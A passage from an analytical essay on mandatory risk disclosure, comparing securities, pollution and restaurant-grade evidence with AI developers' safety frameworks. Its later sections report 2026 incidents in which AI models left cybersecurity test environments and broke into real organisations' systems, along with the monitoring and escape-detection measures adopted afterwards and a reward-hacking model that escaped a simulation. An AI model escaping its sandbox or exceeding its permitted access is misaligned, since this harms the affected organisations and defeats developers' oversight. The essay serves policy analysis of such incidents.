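This is fairly strong evidence that the rule changed what firms wrote. Annual reports were getting longer anyway, but the comparison with the executives' discussion allows for that, and disclosure by firms unlikely to be sued jumped in the year the rule took effect. The table may understate the rule's effect on the firms it bound, because small companies could skip the section and the group unlikely to be sued contained more of them. The main weakness is that the rule applied to everyone at once, so there was no unaffected group of similar firms for comparison.

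The last row measures copying. Nelson and Pritchard broke each text into overlapping sequences of three words and compared each year's set with the set from the year before. For example, suppose a firm writes "we may lose key staff this year" and then, a year later, "we may lose key customers this year". Each sentence contains five sequences. They share two ("we may lose" and "may lose key") and contain eight different ones between them, so the similarity score is

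$$\frac{2}{8} = 0.25$$

Identical texts score 1, and two different companies' risk sections typically score about 0.01 or 0.02, so a score of 0.77 from one year to the next means that a firm mostly copied its old text. The low group's score fell in 2005, when the law required those firms to write new sections, but it quickly returned to its previous level as many of them went back to copying.

Firms also seem to have added more than they removed, so their disclosures mostly get longer. Nelson and Pritchard found that firms wrote more when their risk of a lawsuit rose but didn't write less when it fell. Once a lawyer has drafted a warning, keeping it has almost no downside, while removing it could look careless if the event then happened.

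After the rule, readability improved among firms less likely to be sued and may have got slightly worse among those more likely to be sued. The rule also affected what investors could learn. Before 2005, a longer-than-expected risk section from a firm likely to be sued predicted a more volatile share price in the following year, and a price that moved more strongly with the market. A longer section from a firm less likely to be sued predicted neither. After 2005, Nelson and Pritchard could find no statistical difference between the groups, and longer sections predicted volatility in both. But they no longer predicted stronger movement with the market, even for the firms likely to be sued. The groups therefore converged partly because disclosure improved among firms less likely to be sued, and partly because the other firms' risk sections became slightly less informative to investors.

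### Side effects of a disclosure rule

A disclosure rule can also change what firms publish voluntarily. Researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology compared firms that had described their risks before 2005 with those that began afterwards. According to the university's summary (HKUST, 2022), the late starters went on to issue more forecasts and other forward-looking statements, because managers thought the compulsory warnings had reduced the legal risk of doing so.

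Other disclosure rules led some firms to leave the markets they covered. Nelson and Pritchard describe earlier research on a 1999 rule that extended disclosure duties to companies on one lightly regulated American share market. Many of those companies moved to an even less regulated market to escape it. AI developers can similarly avoid publishing a report under California's law by keeping a model internal, because the law requires one only when a model reaches outside users. This gives them an incentive to keep models internal, though nobody has shown that a company has done so for this reason.

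Requiring a disclosure may also make it more believable. In 2008 the SEC excused companies worth less than $75 million from certain disclosures. Shares of the companies that kept disclosing still became harder to trade, though less so than shares of those that stopped. Researchers attribute this to investors trusting a disclosure more when the firm can't simply drop it. Anthropic can drop its Risk Reports by rewriting its own policy, so readers have some reason to value them less than identical reports required by law.

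### Does the text carry information?

The 2005 rule doesn't require a firm to estimate how likely a risk is or what it would cost, so critics expected companies to list everything that could conceivably go wrong. *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings* (Campbell, Chen and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of Remington Arms, a gun maker that warned in 2009 about economic downturns, weather, acts of God and risks it did not yet know about.

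They then tested whether the average firm was that vague. They used software to extract the risk sections from 9,076 annual reports covering 2005 to 2008. The average section had 4,902 words and took up 10.7% of the report. They counted words from a list of more than 300 risk terms, sorted into categories such as financial, legal and tax risk, and compared the counts with measures of risk from before publication.

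Firms that faced more risk wrote more about it and gave more space to the kinds of risk they were most exposed to. A company with a lot of debt, for instance, would tend to write more about borrowing. Investors also seemed to learn from the text. When a firm's risk section was longer than expected, given last year's section and the firm's circumstances, its share price tended to fall around the filing date and to be more volatile afterwards. The gap between the shares' buying and selling prices also narrowed, which suggests that well-informed investors had less of an advantage over others.

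Last year's text and the firm's measurable characteristics explained about 80% of the variation in these sections, so only about a fifth was new information. The compulsory text did carry information, but the study has no data from before the rule, so it can't show that the rule produced that information. Some firms may have moved old warnings into the new section.

Todd Kravet and Volkan Muslu (2013) covered both periods by counting sentences about risk in annual reports from 1994 to 2007. They found that an increase in these sentences was associated with more trading and a more volatile share price around the filing date. The link was weaker for changes specific to one firm than for changes across its industry, which gives the critics some support.

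Quarterly updates to risk factors may be more informative than the annual list. *The Information Content of Risk Factor Disclosures in Quarterly Reports* found that firms that made such updates had lower share returns around the filing date. This makes sense, since a firm that changes its warnings mid-year usually has a reason.

### Specific words and boilerplate

Counting risk words doesn't show whether a sentence is useful. "One of our suppliers may fail" and "Microsoft, which supplies 40% of our parts, may fail" contain about as many risk words, but only the second gives an investor something to check. In *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) measured this difference by using software to count the names of people, places and organisations, as well as sums of money, percentages, dates and times, and dividing the total by the length of the risk-factor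 section.

In 14,865 annual reports from 2006 to 2011, firms used about five such specific words or phrases in every hundred words. Students who scored a sample by hand broadly agreed with the software, with a correlation of 0.51. Share prices moved more when a section was more specific, but the effect was small. An increase of one standard deviation in specificity added 8 basis points (0.08 percentage points) to the price movement around the filing, which averaged about 4%. Sums of money and dates contributed most.

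To check for false results, Hope and colleagues also tested whether each firm's 2006 specificity score "predicted" share price reactions between 2001 and 2004, before the rule existed. It didn't, so specificity probably isn't just a sign of some permanent feature of the firm. In a smaller sample of 627 cases, Morgan Stanley analysts reliably judged the range of possible future share prices only for firms with highly specific risk sections.

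Hope and colleagues also found that firms that spent heavily on research wrote less specific sections, and that the market reacted to specific wording only among firms that spent less. They use research spending to measure how much a firm has to lose by revealing information to competitors, which is the cost Verrecchia describes. Frontier AI developers spend enormous amounts on research, so they are close to the worst case for specific disclosure. The study also found that firms added specific words more slowly than they added words overall, so their sections became longer without becoming proportionally more useful.

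In *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure*, Travis Dyer, Mark Lang and Lorien Stice-Lawrence (2017) found that the typical annual report roughly doubled in length between 1996 and 2013, to nearly 50,000 words. Reports also became more repetitive, more similar to the previous year's, more full of boilerplate, less specific and harder to read. The researchers used software to sort the text into 150 topics and found that risk factors, asset valuation and internal controls accounted for virtually all of the extra length. New regulatory requirements explained most of the growth.

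The studies of the disclosure rule disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Campbell and colleagues compared firms over the rule's first four years, while Dyer and colleagues followed the whole system for 18 years. A document can also be both informative and full of boilerplate. Suppose that a firm in trouble adds ten pages of standard warnings and a healthy firm adds two. None of these warnings contains new information, but an investor who compares the page counts can learn which firm's lawyers are more worried.

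The evidence conflicts mainly on whether risk disclosures stayed informative. Anne Beatty, Lin Cheng and Haiwen Zhang (2019) found that investors reacted strongly to unexpected risk-factor text before and during the 2008 financial crisis, and much less afterwards. If firms keep adding warnings and rarely remove any, the section's length gradually stops distinguishing one firm from another. A study of 50 large companies, described in Help Net Security's *The corporate risk factor disclosure landscape*, also found their risk factors vague and repetitive.

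The SEC has objected to vague risk disclosures. In one letter, for instance, its staff told the building-materials firm Eagle Materials that a warning about its pension fund was "too broad and generic". The SEC also now requires a two-page summary when a firm's risk section runs beyond 15 pages. But the American Accounting Association's *Connecting the Dots* reports that, in a test with 100 ordinary investors, adding such a summary to a modified annual report did not change their judgements.

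Investors may not always reward specific wording. *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures Jointly Affect Investor Judgments* reports experiments in which people were more willing to invest when given more detail about a risk's causes, and less willing when given more detail about its consequences. A company that wanted to look safe could therefore be precise about why something might go wrong and vague about what would happen next. Readers of AI risk reports could watch for this, because a detailed account of how a model might misbehave can feel reassuring even if the report gives little detail about how many people would be hurt.

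### What AI developers published before and after

The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and California's in January 2026. By then twelve companies had published safety frameworks, so the laws did not create the practice.

Alexander Wan, Kevin Klyman and colleagues published the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index in December 2025, just before the California law took effect, which makes it a useful baseline. It scores developers on 100 indicators, including what they disclose about training data, computing power, risks and how people use their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, partly because the researchers had added companies and made the indicators harder to meet. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Even allowing for the changes to the index, voluntary disclosure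 was not improving by itself before the law.

The index also covers much that the new laws don't. A company could comply fully with California's law and still lose marks for revealing nothing about its training data, so scores in a future edition could change little even if disclosure of catastrophic risk had improved a lot.

The Future of Life Institute's grades cover the period more closely, because one edition came out in winter 2025 and the next in July 2026. Of the eight companies in both, only Meta's overall grade rose, from a D to a D+. Four fell, including xAI's, from a D to an F, and three stayed the same. The overall grades reflect much besides disclosure, and the newer edition added two indicators on harm, so they are at best a rough guide to changes in disclosure.

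The Future of Life Institute found more change in the frameworks themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. Google DeepMind added coverage of manipulation, misalignment and internal use of models, and Meta described its threat models in more detail. The institute thought some of these documents still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who makes decisions. Over the same period, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped their pledges to pause.

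California's law probably did not cause Anthropic to weaken its pledges. Anthropic's stated reason was that pausing alone would achieve little, and it moved its legal duties into a separate document. But the law does give companies a reason to weaken their pledges. California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, so a company that isn't sure it would keep a promise has a good reason to delete it before it becomes enforceable. The timing fits both explanations.

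The clearest sign of the law's effect is Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic published it in December 2025, just before California's duties began, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. Williams and Freund mention the compliance framework only in a footnote, and most commentary on Anthropic ignores it. In its February Risk Report, Anthropic explained that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, for dangers such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and deals with legal definitions elsewhere.

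| | Voluntary policy and Risk Reports | Compliance framework |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a catastrophe | Threats to human existence, or the breakdown of global systems | California's legal definition, which has a much lower threshold |
| Cyberattacks | Removed from the policy in February 2026 | Covered |
| Rating of the remaining risk | Yes, in words | The law doesn't require one |
| Can California fine Anthropic for breaking it? | Presumably not | Yes |

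The second row is the best evidence that compulsory disclosure changes what a developer reports. Anthropic stopped treating cyberattacks as a priority in the policy it controls, but it still has to explain in public how it manages them. Similarly, OpenAI now covers mass manipulation only in the framework it wrote for regulators. In both cases, the law required the company to report a risk it would otherwise have left out.

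The last two rows are less encouraging because the document that readers find most informative, with its ratings and admissions, is one Anthropic could stop publishing. Williams and Freund think the information in the Risk Reports is broadly in line with what California expects in its confidential quarterly summaries. If so, Anthropic already publishes much of what it could legally tell only the state, though no law requires it to.

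### An alleged breach

In February 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's law, in one of the first public allegations of its kind. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as "High" capability for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that the framework called for safeguards at that level against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving its developers or sabotaging research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

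OpenAI disagreed, saying these safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber capability with the ability to work independently for long periods, and that its tests suggested the model lacked that ability. It accepted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it was confident it had complied with the law.

The complaint shows that disclosure can work roughly as its supporters hope. An outside group with no special access compared two public documents, the framework and the system card, and found what looked like a contradiction. But the comparison settles little, because the dispute is over the meaning of a sentence that OpenAI wrote and can rewrite, as long as it justifies the change. Only the attorney general can take a company to court for breaking its framework, and would have to prove which reading was correct.

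Under the 1995 Act, an American firm whose securities disclosures contain boilerplate warnings risks losing its legal protection, so its lawyers have a reason to be specific. California's AI law instead gives developers a reason to be vague, since a vague promise is harder to break. Its good-faith exemption for statements about risk weakens that incentive a little, but it excuses honest mistakes without rewarding precise wording. Lawmakers could copy the legal protection in securities law as well as the penalties, for instance by partly shielding a developer that had published a specific warning, with numbers, about what later went wrong.

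### What developers tell investors

Listed companies that develop AI also describe its risks in their annual reports. In its report for 2018, Alphabet, Google's parent company, warned that products using AI could raise ethical, technological and legal problems that might damage its brands and reduce demand. Microsoft warned in the same year that flawed algorithms or biased data could lead to legal liability or harm its reputation. Meta's report for 2024 discusses AI under a heading about the risk that its AI projects may not succeed, and mentions misinformation, discrimination and cybersecurity there.

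These warnings are honest, but they are about risks to the company. Meta's annual report covers how AI might affect its business, reputation and results, while its safety framework covers whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

An invented example shows why even a perfectly candid filing would say little about catastrophe. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion has a 0.1% chance each year of contributing to a disaster that kills a million people and destroys the company. The expected losses are

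$$0.001 \times \$500\text{bn} = \$500\text{m} \qquad 0.001 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 1{,}000 \text{ deaths}$$

The shareholders lose a thousandth of the company's value, which is less than the share price moves on an ordinary day, while everyone else faces a thousand expected deaths a year. Because investors can't lose more than their shares are worth, a document written for them leaves out nearly all of the harm, as does the money column in a company's own risk register.

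Anthropic has been writing for both audiences since it listed its shares in November 2026. A company going public has an unusually strong reason to warn about everything, because investors can sue over a material omission without proving intent to mislead, and the 1995 Act's protection for forecasts doesn't cover initial offerings. A long and alarming list of risks from such a company is therefore weak evidence that it is more worried than its rivals.

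The most revealing comparison will be between Anthropic's Risk Reports and its investor filings over time. If Anthropic raises a rating in its next Risk Report, it should also update the following quarterly filing, provided it thinks the change matters to investors. A Risk Report that became milder while the investor warnings grew more serious would deserve an explanation. Anthropic's lawyers will presumably check the documents against each other, which could make the Risk Reports more accurate or blander.

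### What a handful of firms can show

Nelson and Pritchard studied 293 firms over 15 years. The evidence on AI developers covers about a dozen companies over less than two years, and only about five of them changed their disclosures in a way that could reflect the new laws.

Suppose each of those five had a 50% chance of publishing a fuller framework during the period even without a law. The chance that all five would do so is then

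$$0.5^5 \approx 3\%$$

which makes the law look important. But these companies were revising their frameworks constantly before any law required it, and Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy in three years. If the chance was really 80%, the figure becomes

$$0.8^5 \approx 33\%$$

and the pattern is unremarkable. The answer depends almost entirely on a number that nobody knows. The calculation also assumes that the companies decide independently, although they read and copy one another's frameworks. Five companies that follow one leader are closer to a single observation than to five.

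An expected law can also change what firms disclose before it takes effect. *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat*, by Suijs and Wielhouwer, presents a model in which firms disclose more "voluntarily" when they fear a law, and mostly disclose just enough to prevent one. Each firm also has a reason to leave this disclosure to others, which is one way self-regulation can fail. AI developers wrote their first frameworks while governments were openly discussing regulation, so some of the voluntary disclosure in 2024 and 2025 may be an early effect of the laws that followed. If so, a before-and-after comparison would understate the effect of regulation.

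Other events in 2026 could each have led companies to publish more about their risks: models became much more capable, agents broke into other organisations' systems, and Anthropic prepared to sell shares. In a simple comparison, any resulting increase in disclosure would look like an effect of California's law.

The stated purpose of a company's documents is better evidence of the law's effect than the count of companies. We can safely conclude that the law produced Anthropic's compliance framework and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, because the companies wrote them to comply with it. It is much harder to say whether the law made any company more candid. Singer and colleagues see giving policymakers evidence as the point of California's law. By that standard, the most useful disclosures of 2026 were Anthropic's admission about its contractor traffic and OpenAI's explanation of why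 Astra had reached its highest cybersecurity threshold. Both appeared in documents that the companies chose to publish, although Anthropic notes that its Risk Reports may also meet some legal requirements.

The experience of 2005 suggests that this is what to expect early on. The rule changed disclosure most at reluctant firms, while firms with strong reasons of their own to disclose continued to write more than the law required. xAI and Meta are therefore better places than Anthropic to look for the effect of California's law, and so far their records suggest opposite conclusions.

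Better tests will be possible over the next two years. When New York's stricter wording takes effect in January 2027, researchers could check whether each company's framework becomes more specific. Illinois adds audits a year later. Researchers could also compare topics within one company's documents. California requires a developer to explain how it manages its own staff's use of its models, but not how those models might affect jobs or the concentration of power. If the required topics become more specific from one version to the next while the optional ones don't, the law is the likely cause, even with only five companies to study. Researchers could easily measure specificity with Hope and colleagues' count of names, dates and figures.

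## Does disclosure change what firms do?

A company can make its safety framework far more specific without making its models any safer. Disclosure changes a company's behaviour only if people outside it act on the information. *Full Disclosure* (2007), by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, compares eighteen disclosure policies, including nutrition labels and school report cards, and describes how this happens. First, people have to read and understand the information. It then has to be relevant to a choice they face, such as which school to pick, and lead them to choose differently. Finally, the company has to notice the change, connect it to what it disclosed, and decide that improving is worthwhile.

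The chain breaks easily. If reading, understanding, acting and responding each had a 70% chance of happening, the whole chain would work only about a quarter of the time:

$$0.7^4 \approx 24\%$$

Fung, Graham and Weil found that many disclosure policies fail, often because the information is incomplete, hard to understand or irrelevant to the people meant to use it.

### Factories that had to publish their pollution

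In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later Congress required US factories to report how many pounds they released each year of several hundred toxic chemicals. The law didn't limit the releases. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published the first figures, known as the Toxics Release Inventory, in June 1989.

James Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) examined how journalists and investors reacted to the Toxics Release Inventory. Journalists were more likely to write about companies that reported more pollution. On the day the inventory was published, the companies in it lost an average of $4.1 million in value, relative to an estimate of how their shares would normally have moved with the market that day. For a company worth $1.5 billion, that is less than 0.3%, which is smaller than an ordinary day's movement and shows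 up only in an average across many companies.

Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen followed the companies afterwards in *Information as Regulation* (1997) and found that the 40 or so whose shares had fallen most cut their emissions by more than other companies in their industries. This is some of the best evidence that disclosure can change what companies do through its effect on investors. But a fall of 0.3% is small compared with ordinary daily price movements, so some of those companies' shares must have dropped that day for unrelated reasons. The study also can't separate the effect of investor pressure from that of embarrassment at appearing in the newspaper, or of managers seeing the totals for the first time.

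Reported releases fell by nearly half over the next decade. Disclosure can't account for the whole drop, because Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990 and the EPA ran a voluntary programme to reduce some of the same chemicals. The factories also calculated the figures themselves.

Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton checked those figures in 2006 by comparing them with readings from the EPA's own air monitors. The monitors didn't always show a similar drop where factories had reported a large one. De Marchi and Hamilton also looked at the first digits of the reported numbers. In many sets of naturally varying figures, the share of numbers that begin with the digit $d$ is close to

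$$\log_{10}\left(1+\tfrac{1}{d}\right)$$

so about 30% begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. Reports on lightly regulated chemicals fitted the pattern. Reports on lead and nitric acid, which are heavily regulated, did not. Rounded guesses could cause this as well as deliberate misreporting, so the test doesn't prove that anyone lied. It does suggest that the figures were least reliable where an honest one could cause the most trouble.

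AI developers also write their own risk ratings, and nobody has independent measurements to check them against, of the kind air monitors provide for pollution. METR's reviews come closest, but they cover only companies that give METR access.

### Grades in restaurant windows

In January 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a letter grade for hygiene, to display where customers could see it. Inspectors gave an A for a score of 90 or more out of 100, a B for the 80s and a C for the 70s. These conditions are close to ideal for disclosure, because customers see the grade as they are deciding where to eat, understand it at once, and can easily go to another restaurant.

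Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) studied restaurant hygiene grade cards in Los Angeles County, where cities made posting the cards compulsory at different times. Hygiene scores rose by about 5% where posting was compulsory and by about 4% where it was voluntary. Revenue rose by nearly 6% at restaurants with an A, barely changed at those with a B and fell by about 1% at those with a C. Since inspectors might have become more generous, Jin and Leslie also looked at hospital records. Admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20% compared with the rest of California.

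Los Angeles County's restaurant hygiene grades were for years the standard example of disclosure that works, because hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell after they were introduced. In 2019, Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined the case with more complete data and found no good evidence that the grades had caused the fall. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit southern California before the grades arrived, so admissions were bound to fall as it ended. Neighbouring counties without grades showed the same apparent improvement.

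The evidence on revenue is still good, so customers probably did read the grade cards and act on them. It is much less certain that kitchens became cleaner, because the remaining evidence is inspection scores, and inspectors may have scored differently because they knew that 89 meant a B.

### The case against compulsory disclosure

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that compulsory disclosure usually fails and that lawmakers should mostly stop using it. Lawmakers like it because it costs the government little and seems to respect people's freedom to choose. But it works only if lawmakers pick the right information, companies present it well, and people read, understand and use it, which most people don't. A separate study of online software shoppers found that only one or two in every 1,000 opened the licence agreement.

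They think the problem is worse than any single form suggests, because people face too many disclosures to read them all, even if each were good. Shortening the forms doesn't solve this, because a decision about a mortgage is complicated and a simple form leaves out some of what makes it so. Disclosure can also do harm by letting lawmakers feel that they have dealt with a problem.

Supporters of disclosure usually reply that it works when the information is simple and the reader has a real choice, as with the restaurant cards. They add that most people don't need to read a document if a journalist, an analyst or a regulator reads it for them. For example, the investors in Hamilton's study did not all read the tables of chemicals themselves.

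Catastrophic AI risk meets neither condition for ordinary customers, because the information is complicated and choosing well does little to protect the person who chooses. Someone who avoids a dirty restaurant lowers their own risk of food poisoning, but someone who switches to a safer chatbot faces almost the same risk of an engineered pandemic, because other people still use the less safe ones. Shareholders have a choice but bear very little of the harm. That leaves governments, employees and rival developers as the readers most likely to matter, and rivals read one disclosure very closely in the summer of 2026.

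### One disclosure and four companies

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had done this during an internal cybersecurity test, after leaving the test environment and reaching the internet. OpenAI published these findings before it had finished investigating.

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company then searched its records of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. The tests belonged to Irregular, an outside firm, and a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the tests connected to the internet.

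| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | The earliest of Anthropic's three incidents |
| May | Google's Gemini enters three organisations' systems during Irregular's tests |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts searching and stops its cybersecurity tests |
| 24 July | Anthropic has identified all three incidents |
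| 27 July | Anthropic informs Irregular and starts contacting the organisations affected |
| Late July | Irregular informs the AI developers whose models were involved |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its findings |
| 5 or 6 August | Meta's incident becomes public |
| Mid-September | Google's incidents become public |

Anthropic started searching after two days and took one more to find everything it later reported. Before that, Anthropic and Irregular had both missed the earliest incident for about three months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything either.

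The causal evidence in this case is better than in most studies of disclosure. Anthropic wrote that it began the search in response to OpenAI's announcement, the dates fit, and it is hard to think of another reason for it to examine those records that week. Conditions were also unusually favorable for the announcement to have this effect. Anthropic had experts who understood it, ran similar tests, and already had the records. It also had good reason to hurry, since it would have looked much worse if someone else had found the incidents first.

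The type of information mattered too. OpenAI described an event, so a rival could search for similar ones. If OpenAI had instead announced that its risk from internal testing had risen from "low" to "medium", Anthropic would not have known what to look for.

Companies received some of the information privately. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports Irregular's statement that the breaches in its tests at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were a single issue, and that it told the companies in late July. RMF24's *Google ujawnia. Jego sztuczna inteligencja włamała się do trzech obcych systemów* reports that Google learned of its incidents when Irregular reviewed its own work after the Hugging Face disclosure. The public disclosure therefore prompted the review, but a shared supplier passed the results to companies that might not have looked.

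Companies did not always publish the incidents they learned about. Accounts of Meta's case differ. Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester's letter to the company refers to a disclosure on 5 August, while Fortune (2026) reports that The Information broke the story the next day and that Meta then confirmed it. Google had told the affected organisations and federal agencies, but it said nothing in public until *The Wall Street Journal* reported its incidents in September. According to Financial Express' *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests*, Google's explanation was that its safety measures had worked, because Gemini stopped once it identified the organisations as real. That reasoning is understandable, but other developers would want to know about a model that gets into three organisations before it stops.

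Even OpenAI's disclosure was not entirely voluntary. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and was investigating it, so OpenAI risked exposure if it stayed silent. The episode therefore can't show that companies will disclose incidents that no victim has noticed. Anthropic did disclose such incidents, but Google, which had the same kind of incident, did not. One episode also can't show whether a law would have produced the same result, especially since California's reporting rules may not have covered a breach that injured nobody.

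### What the companies changed

Both companies announced new safeguards in August. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company now monitors the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI found that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. At the time, it used similar monitoring elsewhere in the company, but not on these tests.

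Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a system that detects a model trying to leave a test environment, blocks the action and alerts a person. The company paused its cybersecurity tests until it had new measures in place, and some higher-risk training for several weeks. It also asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with weakened safeguards to follow new rules, including no internet access by default, live monitoring and clear instructions to the model about what is off limits.

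OpenAI would probably have made its changes without publishing anything, since it had discovered the problem itself and had good reason to fix it. Anthropic's changes are better evidence that disclosure affects what firms do, because without OpenAI's announcement it might not have known that it had a problem. Not all of Anthropic's changes count, though, because it had already begun a company-wide effort to improve security in April and had frozen changes to its training environments for about a month that spring.

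Anthropic also learned from OpenAI's account of a different kind of failure. Anthropic's models had used a connection that someone had left open by mistake, while OpenAI's had broken through a barrier. Anthropic wrote that OpenAI's account made clear it should strengthen its own barrier as well. It used details that OpenAI had shared to simulate the incident, then tested a model it had deliberately trained on 80 flawed tasks that rewarded cheating. That model broke out of the simulated test environment and attacked simulated outside systems. None of the publicly available Claude models that Anthropic tested misbehaved to the same degree.

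The companies report all of this about themselves, and nobody outside them has published a measurement of whether such incidents have become rarer. An apparent decline could mean that the safeguards work or that companies have become more reluctant to disclose.

In October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish assessments without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions. The arrangement could eventually help show whether disclosure changes what firms do, but the July disclosures were only one of several pressures on Anthropic by then.

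### What Congress did with the information

On 10 August, 29 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and 22 to Anthropic, according to Business Standard's *US House Democrats seek answers from OpenAI, Anthropic over rogue AI agents*. The letter to Anthropic, published by Rep. Greg Casar's office (2026), contained 17 questions and asked the company to release its logs of the incidents by 24 August. Anthropic replied that day and OpenAI a week later, but neither released the logs.

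Greg Casar, the Texas congressman who led the effort, called both replies insufficient. Casar (2026) wrote to Anthropic that it had not fully answered most of the questions, including how often its internal models had acted outside their permitted boundaries in the past year. He also asked what period and which models the 141,006 runs covered, and whether the company could now confirm that there were only three incidents. Casar (2026) asked OpenAI how it had classified the models under its Preparedness Framework, and whether the required safeguards were in place before the test began. The companies did not answer these questions in their published documents.

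One company's disclosure can also help outsiders question another. OpenAI had admitted that an internal team noticed some of the unauthorised behaviour in late May, but that the leaders responding to a related problem in July didn't know its significance. In a second round of questions, Casar then asked Anthropic whether anyone there, or at Irregular, had seen anything unusual before 23 July.

But the letters had little force, because House Democrats were in the minority and could not call a hearing or issue a subpoena. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee, was in a stronger position. He opened an investigation in September and gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) doubted that OpenAI would comply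 and saw the investigation mainly as a concession to public anger. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement.

Ten representatives from both parties then urged House leaders to pass AI legislation, writing that Congress could not rely on "self-selected public reporting of incidents of concern", as quoted in FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. By early December Congress had three broad proposals and no new law. The disclosures had persuaded some lawmakers that they needed more information, and possibly a regulator, but gave no member of Congress the power to make a company change.

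Rivals responded within days, while legislators were still writing letters two months later. That makes sense because Anthropic could act on its own records immediately. The company that responded most quickly also chose what to search for, what to fix and what to publish.

### When disclosure does harm

Full disclosure of the logs Casar requested could help attackers repeat a successful break-in and could expose the victims' data. Anthropic promised a lightly redacted transcript of one incident and held back the others to protect the organisations affected. Casar's objection was also fair, because without the logs outsiders couldn't test Anthropic's claim that its ordinary safeguards would have prevented the incidents. Publishing less and letting an independent reviewer see everything would address both concerns, and Anthropic was arranging for METR to have access to all the transcripts.

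*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes sorting information by who needs it. Details of how a company trains its models would go only to governments. Risk assessments, safety incidents and near misses would also go to independent experts and to other developers, but only to developers that contribute information themselves. That condition would give a company like Google a reason to report an incident even if it saw no need to tell the public. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the categories are hard to separate, because a method for making a model safer can also reveal how to make it more capable.

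Disclosure can also reassure people too much. Six bad runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500, sounds tiny, but a company that ran ten times as many tests under the same conditions would expect about 60, and each one could harm a real organisation. The six are also only the bad runs that the search found.

Disclosing a problem may make people behave worse. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) asked volunteers to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who could see the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. When those advisers had to disclose this, they gave more inflated advice, and the volunteers didn't discount it enough to make up the difference. The experiment concerned conflicts of interest, so it is only loosely relevant to AI companies. Still, a developer might feel freer to take a risk once it has warned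 people about it.

Legal exposure gives companies a more direct reason to stay quiet. The August letter to Anthropic raised the company's possible negligence and called for an investigation into its "culpability". CNA noted that prosecutors could argue that a company had recklessly allowed its AI system to commit a crime. Suppose that admitting an incident would cost a company $10 million in legal trouble and lost business, and that being caught hiding it would cost $30 million. Looking only at its own costs, the company does better to hide the incident whenever the chance of being caught is below

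$$\frac{10}{30} \approx 33\%$$

A shared testing firm raises that chance because more people know. For an incident inside one company's own systems, it could be much lower.

The same pressure can make staff less frank with each other, a concern ministers raised in the NHS register dispute. Hawley cited evidence that OpenAI "knew that the AI agents were exhibiting rogue behavior" and called its conduct reckless. OpenAI says that one team saw warning signs and that the people in charge of the response did not understand them. Employees at any AI company could conclude that an early written warning may later appear in a senator's letter. They could also conclude that they should pass warnings on faster, which is the lesson OpenAI says it drew. There is no evidence yet on which effect is stronger.

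Aviation has a partial solution. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots and other aviation staff, and the regulator generally waives the penalty for someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days. Crimes and accidents don't qualify. Whoever ran a similar system for AI developers would need to decide whether Google's three incidents were near misses, because Gemini stopped by itself, or accidents, because it had already got in.
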